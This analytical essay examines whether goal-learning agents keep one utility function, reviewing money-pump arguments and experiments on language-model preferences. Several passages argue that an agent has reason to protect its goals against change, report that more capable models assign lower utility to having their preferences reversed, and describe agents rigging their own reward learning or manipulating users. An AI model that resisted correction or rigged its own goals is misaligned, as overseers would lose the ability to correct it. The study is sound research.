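The premise about lists is plausible, but the conclusion about algorithms doesn't follow. A program can find a new use without a list by combining what it knows about nets, cats and nests when the problem comes up, much as a short grammar can generate sentences that nobody has written down. AI systems already use software tools in ways their designers never listed. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, an online discussion, one reader responds to the claim that an algorithm's actions don't arise from the history of its internal organisation. The reader says that this is an obscure way of talking about memory, and that language models have plenty of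 it in their trained weights and in the text they are working on.

The point about lists still counts against the fact-learning view, even for an agent with a universal prior. The prior covers sequences of observations. These include every future in which a net hangs over a nest, but nothing in them marks the net as useful or the finch as still wild. Trustees who value wild finches need futures described in those terms, and a complete list of observation sequences doesn't contain such descriptions.

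## Whether a rational agent must keep a single utility function

After ten years on the island, the trustees cared about the forest instead of the finch. Suppose that at the start someone had offered them a course that would cause this change. Whether they should have accepted depends on which utility function they should use to judge the offer. The usual answer is the one they have when they receive the offer.

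### Why an agent would protect its goal

If the trustees refuse the course, they will restore the habitat, which scores 0.6 on their present utility function. If they take it, they will later choose a plan that saves the forest but loses the finch, and that plan scores 0 on the same function. So they should refuse, and should even be willing to pay to avoid the course.

Suppose an agent has utility function u and could adopt another, u′. If it keeps u, it will pick whichever later option has the highest expected u. If it adopts u′ and its beliefs stay the same, it will pick an option whose expected u is no higher and often lower. Adopting u′ therefore can't improve the agent's later choices as judged by u, so the agent has a reason to keep u even if u assigns no value to being kept.

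Other considerations can outweigh this reason. If a donor promised to build a finch sanctuary elsewhere once the trustees had taken the course, taking it might save more finches than refusing. Agents who give weight to their future selves, as Pettigrew recommends, might also accept some changes that conflict with their present values.

The argument doesn't apply to the aviary visit, because the trustees kept one utility function over states and candidates throughout. They scored the plans differently afterwards, but the visit helped them to maximise that same function. An agent that refuses the course should therefore welcome the visit.

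Reinterpretation is a harder case. Suppose that, after the geneticists' report, the trustees could attend a seminar that would persuade them that their purpose requires both lineages. They can't use their old utility function to decide whether to go, because it has no score for the outcome in which only the shore birds survive. A trustee may want to protect a particular reading of the purpose, but only if they already lean towards it.

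Bales points out that protecting one's preferences can also mean protecting an inconsistency in them. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. A successor with consistent preferences would have to lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then pay to trade C for A. Its designer prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse. A system that judges by its present preferences may therefore have a reason not to make them consistent.

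### Paying for what one could have kept

Exploitation arguments try to show that inconsistent preferences are irrational, whatever the agent thinks of them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a dean who has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. If the dean charges $20 for each swap, three swaps return the candidate to the original offer, $60 poorer.

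A candidate who foresaw all three offers would stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson changes the scheme. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to leave the full professorship alone. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate professorship for free, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant professorship. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, which they would accept. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and they would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. They pay the $20, although they could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing everything.

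A money-pump argument, in Gustafsson's sense, shows that someone who breaks a supposed rule of rationality would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing every offer in advance. Gustafsson gives such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but his argument for continuity falls just short. Trustees who would pay £100 to remove any risk of extinction, however tiny, violate continuity, but they don't suffer a sure loss because each payment makes extinction slightly less likely. Bales thinks an AI system might reasonably behave like this.

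### When a goal can't rank two options

Completeness is the axiom that an unfinished goal is most likely to violate. One of Bradley's "avatars" valued the shore birds at 0.8, which gave restoration a score of 0.48, above the 0.45 for breeding. The other valued them at 0.5, which gave restoration only 0.30. Because the avatars ranked the plans differently, the trustees had no preference between them.

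The trustees are not indifferent. If they were, any small fee for breeding would make them prefer restoration. But if a fee lowers the value of breeding to 0.44, the first avatar still favours restoration and the second still favours breeding. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) discusses a similar case, a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Some philosophers take it to show that rational preferences can be incomplete, and others that someone's preferences can be indeterminate. The second interpretation fits the trustees better, because they would have a complete ranking if they settled on either reading of their purpose.

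Suppose they hold a contract for breeding. A broker offers to swap it for one for restoration, and then to swap it back if they pay a fee worth 0.01. Neither swap goes against their preferences. But if they make both, they end up with the original contract minus the fee, which both avatars consider worse than where they started.

The trustees could simply refuse the second swap, so the broker can't count on a profit. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would refuse the first one. It might lead to something worse than breeding, and it can't lead to anything the trustees prefer to breeding. Gustafsson then constructs a scheme that turns this caution against them. The broker makes up to four offers, and any deal ends the series:

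1. Pay 0.01 to keep the breeding contract.
2. Pay 0.02 to keep it.
3. Exchange it for restoration at no charge.
4. Exchange it for restoration at a fee of 0.01, or keep breeding for free.

The trustees again reason backwards. At the fourth offer they might choose either option. Refusing the third offer could leave them paying for restoration, and it can't get them anything they prefer to free restoration, so they would accept it. At the second offer they might choose either breeding minus 0.02 or restoration. Refusing the first offer could then cost them 0.02, and it can't get them anything they prefer to breeding minus 0.01, so they pay 0.01 at the first offer. Had they refused every exchange and every fee, they would have ended up with breeding and paid nothing.

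This argument depends on the assumption that an agent should compare only the options still open to it. Someone who rejects that assumption can refuse ever to choose an option that they like less than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, trustees who had swapped breeding for restoration would refuse to buy breeding back. In the longer scheme, they could safely refuse the first offer, because the rule would stop them from paying 0.02 at the second or paying for restoration at the fourth. They would end up with either breeding or restoration and pay nothing, and the rule would never make them choose against a preference.

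Gustafsson replies that an option one has turned down is a sunk cost. Once the trustees have given up free breeding, they can't get it back, so he argues that it shouldn't affect how they compare the remaining options. But an earlier refusal can also reflect how they were inclined to read an unfinished purpose, and sticking to that reading saves them from a sure loss. This doesn't seem irrational. An observer might conclude that they had valued the shore birds at 0.8 all along.

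The dispute matters for predictions about AI because some writers have appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent avoids such losses only if it maximises expected utility. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey start from axioms and don't mention losses. Connecting the axioms to losses takes a money-pump argument with further assumptions. Bales cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley as arguing that no exploitation argument establishes completeness for advanced AI. Bales suspects that one does establish it if the aim is only to model how such a system behaves.

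### Swapping today and swapping back tomorrow

Suppose now that the trustees have complete preferences every day, but different ones on different days. They own a lease on the forest. Today they prefer an aviary, so they pay 1 to swap the lease for it. Tomorrow they prefer the forest, so they pay 1 to swap back. They end up with the same lease and 2 less, which is worse than having made no trades according to both days' utility functions.

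Gustafsson's arguments don't show that these trustees are irrational, because the arguments concern the structure of preferences at one time and assume that those preferences stay constant. Gustafsson doesn't consider it irrational to revise one's preferences. The trustees could also avoid the loss by foreseeing the change. If they knew that they would swap back tomorrow, they would either refuse to swap today or pay extra to make the exchange permanent. The second response protects today's goal by blocking the swap that would serve tomorrow's.

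Trustees who are learning their goal can make the same trades. Suppose they start with a contract for restoration, give even odds that wildness matters, and pay 0.01 to switch to breeding. They then make an unexpected visit to the aviary, feel nothing, and pay another 0.01 to switch back. Each trade was right on the evidence they had. The broker couldn't have counted on the second fee, because the trustees were as likely to feel delight and stay with breeding. But a broker could profit repeatedly from the trustee whose priorities swing between island trips and budget meetings, if that trustee doesn't allow for the swings.

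Bales doubts that such losses are serious enough to make every successful agent satisfy the axioms. Successive governments in a democracy may prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X. Company boards that vote by majority can have cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are consistent. Both kinds of institution survive fierce competition. To exploit an agent's preferences, someone has to know what they are and control the things the agent wants, and fraud may be easier. Satisfying the axioms also takes computation that the agent could use for something else. Bales concludes that competition will push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially where others are likely to exploit them, but will not make them maximise it exactly.

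The comparison with institutions is suggestive at best, because a government's preferences change when different people take over. It still shows that an organisation can do well without one lasting utility function, which is relevant to a trust whose trustees retire.

### Values with no exchange rate

In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Edmonds (1997) argues that an agent may have several utilities that no single function can combine. Someone might want both income and love without there being any exchange rate between them. Edmonds rejects the reply that people's choices reveal the rate. The utility function was supposed to explain those choices, so deriving it from them makes the explanation circular, unless the function also predicts what the person does in other situations.

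Edmonds's main example is a chess player early in a game. Winning is too remote to guide the next move, so the player watches indicators such as the number of pieces, the advance of the pawns, control of the central squares and the time left. The trade-offs between these indicators vary with the position and the opponent. Edmonds infers that the trade-offs result from the player's decision rather than explain it.

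The inference is weak for chess, because a player who cared only about winning would also value a pawn differently in different positions. A pawn doesn't always improve the chance of winning by the same amount. Expected utility theory can represent this player, even if nobody can calculate the probabilities. The finch trust's case is more favourable to Edmonds, since survival and wildness are not signs of some further result that the trustees could check at the end.

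Edmonds thinks that agents with incommensurable utilities have to learn their goals by building a rough model of them, trying it out and accepting partial success. This differs from breaking a known goal into smaller steps. Learning goals this way would also explain why people sometimes switch back and forth between two courses of action while their circumstances barely change. They would have two equally good models of their goals and find neither satisfying for long. The trustees who swapped the forest for an aviary and back could be doing this. Edmonds deliberately leaves empirical evidence aside and offers no data for this explanation.

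### Steering what one learns

An agent that learns its goal by acting may also steer itself towards a goal that is easy to satisfy, if its actions affect what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that must learn its reward function while maximising it. Like Dewey's value learner, it scores each complete history h by the reward functions it might have learned, weighting each function R by its probability P(R | h).

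A learning process is uninfluenceable if the history matters only as evidence about the world. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ), which depend only on the environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

A process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with on average.

In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent they ask. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

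| What the child expects | What the choice of parent affects | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Possibly the answer, but not the odds | Influenceable, but not riggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The answer | Riggable |

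Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets 10 from the banker's reward function but only 1 from the doctor's. In the third case the child asks the mother. Now suppose that asking her lowers the reward by 1 on either function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from the doctor's function. But asking her is the worse option under both of the goals the child might adopt, since the banker's function gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, while the doctor's gives 0 and 1.

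Armstrong and colleagues prove that this danger is general. A process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its reward functions, without changing how the agent learns, so that the best policy is certain to do worse than some alternative by every reward function the agent might learn. They also prove that an uninfluenceable process is never riggable, and that any process that isn't riggable leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough.

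Even a learning process that isn't riggable can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it will want its opponent to win. Reversing the rule leaves the chance that it will want White to win at one half, so this doesn't count as rigging. But the agent will still do it, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

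Armstrong and colleagues also ran the career example as a small simulation, in which a program could move around a grid and collect money or a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as correct. When the program knew that she would say "banker", it still went to ask her before collecting the money, scoring 9.5 instead of a possible 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them. It gave each career a probability of one half until it asked, so it went straight for the money, with an expected score of 4.9. Its score under the doctor's reward function was −0.1.

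The finch trustees could behave in the same way. Suppose they know that the donor who paid for the aviary will tell them that only numbers matter, and that the founder's daughter will tell them that wildness does. If they adopt whichever goal they hear first and judge themselves by it, they can expect to score 0.9 after asking the donor and 0.6 after asking the daughter, so they would ask the donor. If they thought instead that there was already a fact about what the founder wanted, they would gain nothing from choosing whom to ask, because they already know what both would say.

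Armstrong and colleagues illustrate one remedy with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the function itself. It loses that power if its goal is instead what the envelope would have contained had the agent never been switched on. In the simulation, a program with this type of counterfactual goal went straight to the right square.

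But a process that people can modify as it runs is almost certain to be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. That is a serious drawback for the trustees, who didn't know about the two lineages when they started and want to be able to reconsider. Being uninfluenceable also doesn't guarantee that an agent has a good goal. An agent that obeys the instructions in an old envelope is uninfluenceable even if a flatterer or a fool wrote them.

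### Whose judgement counts when people change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers AI systems whose users' goals actually change. In its model, a person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, determines a reward function R_θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the person may score the same event differently before and after θ changes.

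In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob scores being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, showing him a theory every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that such a system might follow:

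| Standard | How it judges the system's actions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's view at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By the person's view at the end | Gives manipulation a free hand, since earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | By the person's view at the start | Can lock in old views or leave the person miserable |
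| Natural shifts | By the views the person would have had without the system | Rules out aiming for better views than those, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the view at each moment, but without altering how views develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate reaction | Can still favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
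| Privileged reward | By one view chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Must be no worse than inaction by every view the person could come to hold | May allow only inaction |

Optimizing for initial reward can be unsafe, even though it gives a system no credit for changing anyone's mind. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then scores every day at −10.

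They also argue that existing methods resemble some of these standards. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is close to final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter.

If a standard gives each complete history a score, expected utility theory can represent a system that follows it. Carroll and colleagues prove this by including the whole history in the state and assigning the score at the end. The system has one fixed utility function even though the person's goals change. The construction works equally well whether the standard respects Bob's first view or rewards converting him.

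Another example shows that we can't choose between the standards from the mathematical structure alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give Diana exactly the same numbers as Bob. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but forbid the system to convert Bob. A rule based only on the states, actions, rewards and probabilities can't give both verdicts.

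One could distinguish the two cases by adding detail. For example, the conspiracy theories are false, and Carroll and colleagues mention the option of judging actions by how the person would score them with correct beliefs. This would catch manipulation that relies on deception, but not a donor who, without lying, flatters a trustee into caring more about one lineage.

The flattered trustee can end up with the same probabilities and utilities as one who reflected at length. To approve of one change and not the other, we need a standard from outside the old and new utility functions, such as Edelman and colleagues' test of whether a new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. We could write that test into a utility function over histories, and expected utility theory would then apply it consistently. But someone would first have to decide that a donor's praise doesn't correct an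 error or omission.

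## What experiments on people and language models show

The finch trustees are invented, so they can't show whether a utility function fits agents that learned their goals. People learned theirs, and perhaps so did large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers train a language model to predict human writing and then adjust it using feedback on its answers, without writing a utility function into it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that such a model absorbs human values from the text but has no goals of its own. Researchers can still ask it to make thousands of choices and check whether one utility function fits them.

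### Whether one ranking fits a model's choices

The newest of these tests, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and not causing physical harm, and came in six levels of severity. Every pair appeared in both orders, so there were 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 altogether. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't have to ask the same question many times.

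| What the test requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking matches the model's likelier answer to every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking matches every answer with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 |
| The answers could come from drawing a ranking at random each time, always with the same odds | 13 of 60 |

If a set fails the 36-of-60 test, its more likely answers contain a cycle, so no utility function over the seven violations can represent it. The rankings that did exist were sensitive to the order of the stories. Wasson and colleagues compared 30 pairs of sets that differed only in which story came first. In 26 pairs, the ranking changed, or the cycles that prevented one did. In one case, reversing the order moved physical harm from the worst of Grok's seven violations to the second least bad.

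Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 sets. Averaging could be misleading in the same way for the trustee whose priorities change between island trips and budget meetings. If she votes for restoration 90% of the time after a trip and 20% of the time after a meeting, and does both equally often, her average is 55%. An observer might wrongly conclude that she has a slight, steady preference for restoration.

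The models had to answer without reasoning first, and reasoning can change their answers. People also reverse moral choices when the order of the options changes, so the result is weaker evidence of a difference between models and people than it may seem.

A language model may have several rankings of the same items. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. If a model had one fixed score for each item and its errors were independent random noise, then a model that picked A over B with probability 0.7 and B over C with probability 0.6 would pick A over C with probability at least 0.7. The models broke this pattern by more than sampling error could explain in nearly every case,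 even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings. The probability of choosing item i over item j is

P(i over j) = Σ π_k · [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)],

where the sum runs over the rankings k. Here π_k is the probability that the model uses ranking k, θ_ik is item i's score in that ranking, and α_k is the chance that the model picks at random instead. The function σ turns a difference between scores into a probability. In most cases the mixture predicted comparisons that the researchers had held back at least as well as a single ranking did, and it did best on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

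This looks like Bradley's group of avatars, except that the avatars take turns instead of having to agree. But several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. One model ranked Denver as the third-largest city in some of its fitted rankings and the 41st in its main one. Denver is 19th, and nobody would say that the model holds plural views about it. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and they distinguish it from plural values by what the question is about, not by the mathematics. Their mixture is one way of drawing a ranking at random, and 47 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets ruled out random drawing. So several rankings may predict a model's choices better than one does without describing them exactly.

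### The case that models have utility functions

Much of this work responds to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that language models have coherent values and that the coherence grows with capability. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the researchers combined the answers into a probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

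They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If wild survival had an average utility of 1, tame survival 0.5, and both a variance of 0.125, the formula would predict that the model picks wild survival 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones, and the larger models' choices contained fewer cycles. An agent that decided every pair by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average, while the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. This is closer to Wasson and colleagues' result than it appears, because each set of seven violations contains 35 triples and a single cycle is enough to fail a set. If each triple had an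 independent 1% chance of a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail, compared with the 40% that failed in their study.

Expected utility theory requires more than a consistent ranking. The utility of a lottery must also equal the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking models about lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gap between the two values was smaller in more capable models, including for events whose probabilities the models had to estimate themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was close to the weighted average over the possible candidates. Jeffrey's theory requires the utility of a proposition to equal such an average over the cases it divides into.

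Mazeika and colleagues also tested what utility models assign to changes in their own preferences. When a model preferred one outcome to another, they added an outcome in which the model would come to hold the opposite preference. More capable models assigned lower utility to larger reversals. This fits the argument that an agent has a reason to protect its utility function, although they don't claim that any model resisted a change. A stated dislike of being changed could also come from the many stories in the training text about machines that don't want to be changed.

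### How much depends on the question

In one result that attracted particular attention, their tests of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced answers that seemed to treat one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had the same model compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o's answers again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries got the same score.

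Some of the apparent completeness therefore came from forcing GPT-4o to choose. The neutral answer may not be accurate either, because developers train chatbots to give acceptable answers, and "no preference" is the acceptable answer to a question about whose life is worth more. Even if the answer is accurate, it could mean either that GPT-4o is indifferent between the lives or that it can't compare them.

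Khan and colleagues found similar instability in language models' answers to opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's responses by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the utilities more strictly by changing the outcomes a little at a time. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these sets after checking that the steps between versions were clear, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model that prefers saving a forest to winning a prize should still prefer it when the forest is bigger. So as the versions improve, the model should choose them over the same unrelated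 outcome at least as often.

Across 16 model configurations, this held for an average of 59.5% of the comparisons between a ladder and a rival. The best configuration managed 80.1%. The models did know which versions were better, since they picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time. The results for models that the researchers ran both with and without reasoning were:

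| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues' account would suggest. Reasoning made that family much more coherent but made GLM-4.5 less so. These models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, which may do better.

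The measure is strict, because one small dip anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. By looser standards the models did well. A smooth rising curve fitted their choices closely, and a simple statistical model given the quality of each version could predict choices that weren't used to fit it. Ajayi and colleagues accept that the models respond to what makes an outcome better, but object that the responses don't form one consistent ordering. The failures were concentrated in some subjects. Without reasoning, the models passed 68% of the comparisons about life and species, but only 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about freedom and religion and that the models reproduce this disagreement. That explanation would fit the idea of several rankings, but they didn't test it.

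Models do much better when the options come with numbers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000 for choices between investment portfolios. But like Maurice when he chose between holidays, the models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a new option shouldn't affect how an agent chooses between the old ones.

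### Whether the fitted utilities move anything else

A utility function that predicts a model's answers to "A or B?" questions might still be unrelated to what the model does outside such questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the fitting procedure on seven models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

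The researchers then had the models produce essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Judges compared the work without knowing which outcome each piece was for. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

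The models could do better than they had been doing, since the work they produced when simply urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Work done for an openly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached, so the information about what the sponsor would fund did affect the models' work.

This is good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as a general source of motivation, but weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. A conscientious translator may care a great deal which charity gets the fee and still translate equally well for either. Mazeika and colleagues also had some success outside the A-or-B format. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, though these answers are still stated preferences. Zhou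 and Ackerman's utilities pass the opening section's test of predicting new choices of the same kind, but fail to explain a different kind of behaviour.

### Gaps in people's preferences

Economists have looked for the gaps in preferences that one might expect if people's goals are unfinished. These gaps are hard to detect because people who have to choose will pick an option even if they have no preference. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) studied choices between risky prospects, whose chances participants knew, and ambiguous ones, whose chances they didn't, and let participants say they were indifferent.

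About half of the participants in Cettolin and Riedl's first experiment chose in a way that doesn't fit complete preferences together with certainty independence. Certainty independence is a weaker version of the independence axiom, requiring only that a preference stay the same when the same certain outcome is mixed into both options. These participants might have complete preferences that violate certainty independence, or they might be unable to compare the prospects. Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to distinguish these two explanations. Among the people who showed the pattern, about half behaved as though their preferences were incomplete, about a third seemed to like leaving the choice to chance, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Further experiments ruled out mistakes, fear of regret and distorted views of probability as explanations.

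If those shares hold generally, about a quarter of people behave in a way that specifically fits incompleteness. Nielsen and Rigotti tested for incompleteness more directly in a larger online experiment. More than 1,300 people compared lotteries over money and could mark the comparisons they did not want the researchers to use in working out their preferences. In the main sample, 39% marked at least one comparison, though few people marked any given one.

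In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people 50 menus of consumer goods and let them choose more than one item from each. Most people came close to maximising a utility function once the analysis allowed for ties, and they typically had more than three ties. If they had been forced to pick a single item, a researcher might have mistaken some of those ties for inconsistency.

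So a utility function describes most people fairly well when they choose between familiar goods, and less well when they don't know the chances. The finch trustees' choice is more like the second case, but harder in one respect, because Cettolin and Riedl's participants knew what the prize was, even though they were unsure how likely they were to win it.

### What a good fit leaves out

Even the best possible result in these tests, one utility function that fitted every choice an agent made on a given day, would not let us predict what the agent would do after reinterpreting its goal. The two trustees who disagreed about the wild song are an example.

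Mazeika and colleagues' election question comes nearest to the finch problem, because it divides one outcome into several. But the models already knew who the candidates might be, whereas the trustees had not known about the second lineage. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders present new outcomes, and a model that fails on them is unlikely to do better with stranger ones. Yet each step only adds more of something the model already cares about, such as a bigger forest, and that is a much easier case than a species that turns out to be two.

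To test this directly, researchers could first fit an agent's utilities over a coarse list of outcomes and ask for its reasons. They could then tell it something that splits one of the outcomes, and see whether its new choices are best predicted by the old utilities, carried over by a rule such as de Blanc's, by the reasons it gave, or by neither. They would also need a comparison group that isn't told this, because a changed ranking alone wouldn't show that a goal had been reinterpreted. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, swapping the order of two stories changed most of the rankings.

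### How researchers represent values

Research on aligning AI with human values commonly fits one function at one time. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) classified how 94 papers on the subject treat values. They judged that 87% use utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% neither define nor describe values. They also judged that 53% treat values as static, counting papers that mention change but don't explain it.

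How Smart and colleagues found the papers affects these figures. They started with four well-known works on training models from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those that dealt centrally with value alignment. In that kind of training, a program usually learns a reward function from people's choices between answers, and the model then learns to score highly on it. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that a sample drawn this way was bound to contain a lot of utility maximisation. It would also have missed philosophical work on changing goals that cited none of the four.

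The figure for static values is the least reliable. Two people read each paper, and they agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static or dynamic, compared with 84.2% on utility maximisation. It seems that most of these papers use a utility function and that many don't say whether the values in it can change.

Smart and colleagues also ask whether anyone should be surprised that models behave as utility theory predicts, when their developers trained them with methods built on it. If feedback training pushes a model towards a single reward function, then a good fit may reflect the training method more than learned goals in general. Comparing models before and after that training could help test this. Ajayi and colleagues included one model that had only learned to predict text, GLM-4.5 Base, and it passed 10.1% of their comparisons, while the finished version passed 79.5%.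 The gap suggests that training contributes to the fit, but this is only one model, and the researchers had to measure its preferences in a different way.

### Models that reason about their own goals

An agent could also reinterpret its goal without new information, by reasoning about it. Seth Herd, who writes about the alignment of language models, described in 2025 how this might happen. A model working on a long task has to keep checking whether each step serves the larger aim. Eventually it may apply the same check to the user's request, and find that no one has specified exactly what larger aim the request serves. Training shaped the model's behaviour but left its highest goals implicit. Herd thinks the model's conclusions would be very hard to predict.

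One reader objected that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it, since people can wonder why they get thirsty but can't decide not to be. Herd answered that hunger strikers override such drives for a goal they have adopted, but conceded part of the point by replacing "changing" with "reinterpreting" in much of the essay. Whether reinterpreting a goal changes it depends on how the goal is described. A model that decides it had misunderstood the purpose of following instructions has kept its goal under one description and lost it under another, like trustees who conclude that preserving the finch had always meant preserving the forest.

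In September 2025, Herd looked for experiments that tested this directly and found none. The closest, from 2024, examined whether models of the GPT-4 generation would move sensibly from a smaller goal to the larger one it served. The 2026 experiments described above don't test it directly either, because they all measure how a model ranks outcomes without having it reconsider what its goals require. Reasoning did change the rankings in Ajayi and colleagues' tests, but those models were reasoning about forests and freedoms rather than about themselves.

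Developers are starting to rely on models' interpretation. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's reason was that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Model Spec treats an instruction as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, within firm limits and under human oversight. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter, which might partly answer the complaint that values held as text don't determine how they should be applied.

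Much like the finch trust's goal, the goal of a model that follows the Model Spec consists of a short statement of purpose, some reasons, and the expectation that someone will work out the rest. Two models could respond the same way in every case that OpenAI used in training and still respond differently when a user's instructions conflict with what that user would want on reflection.
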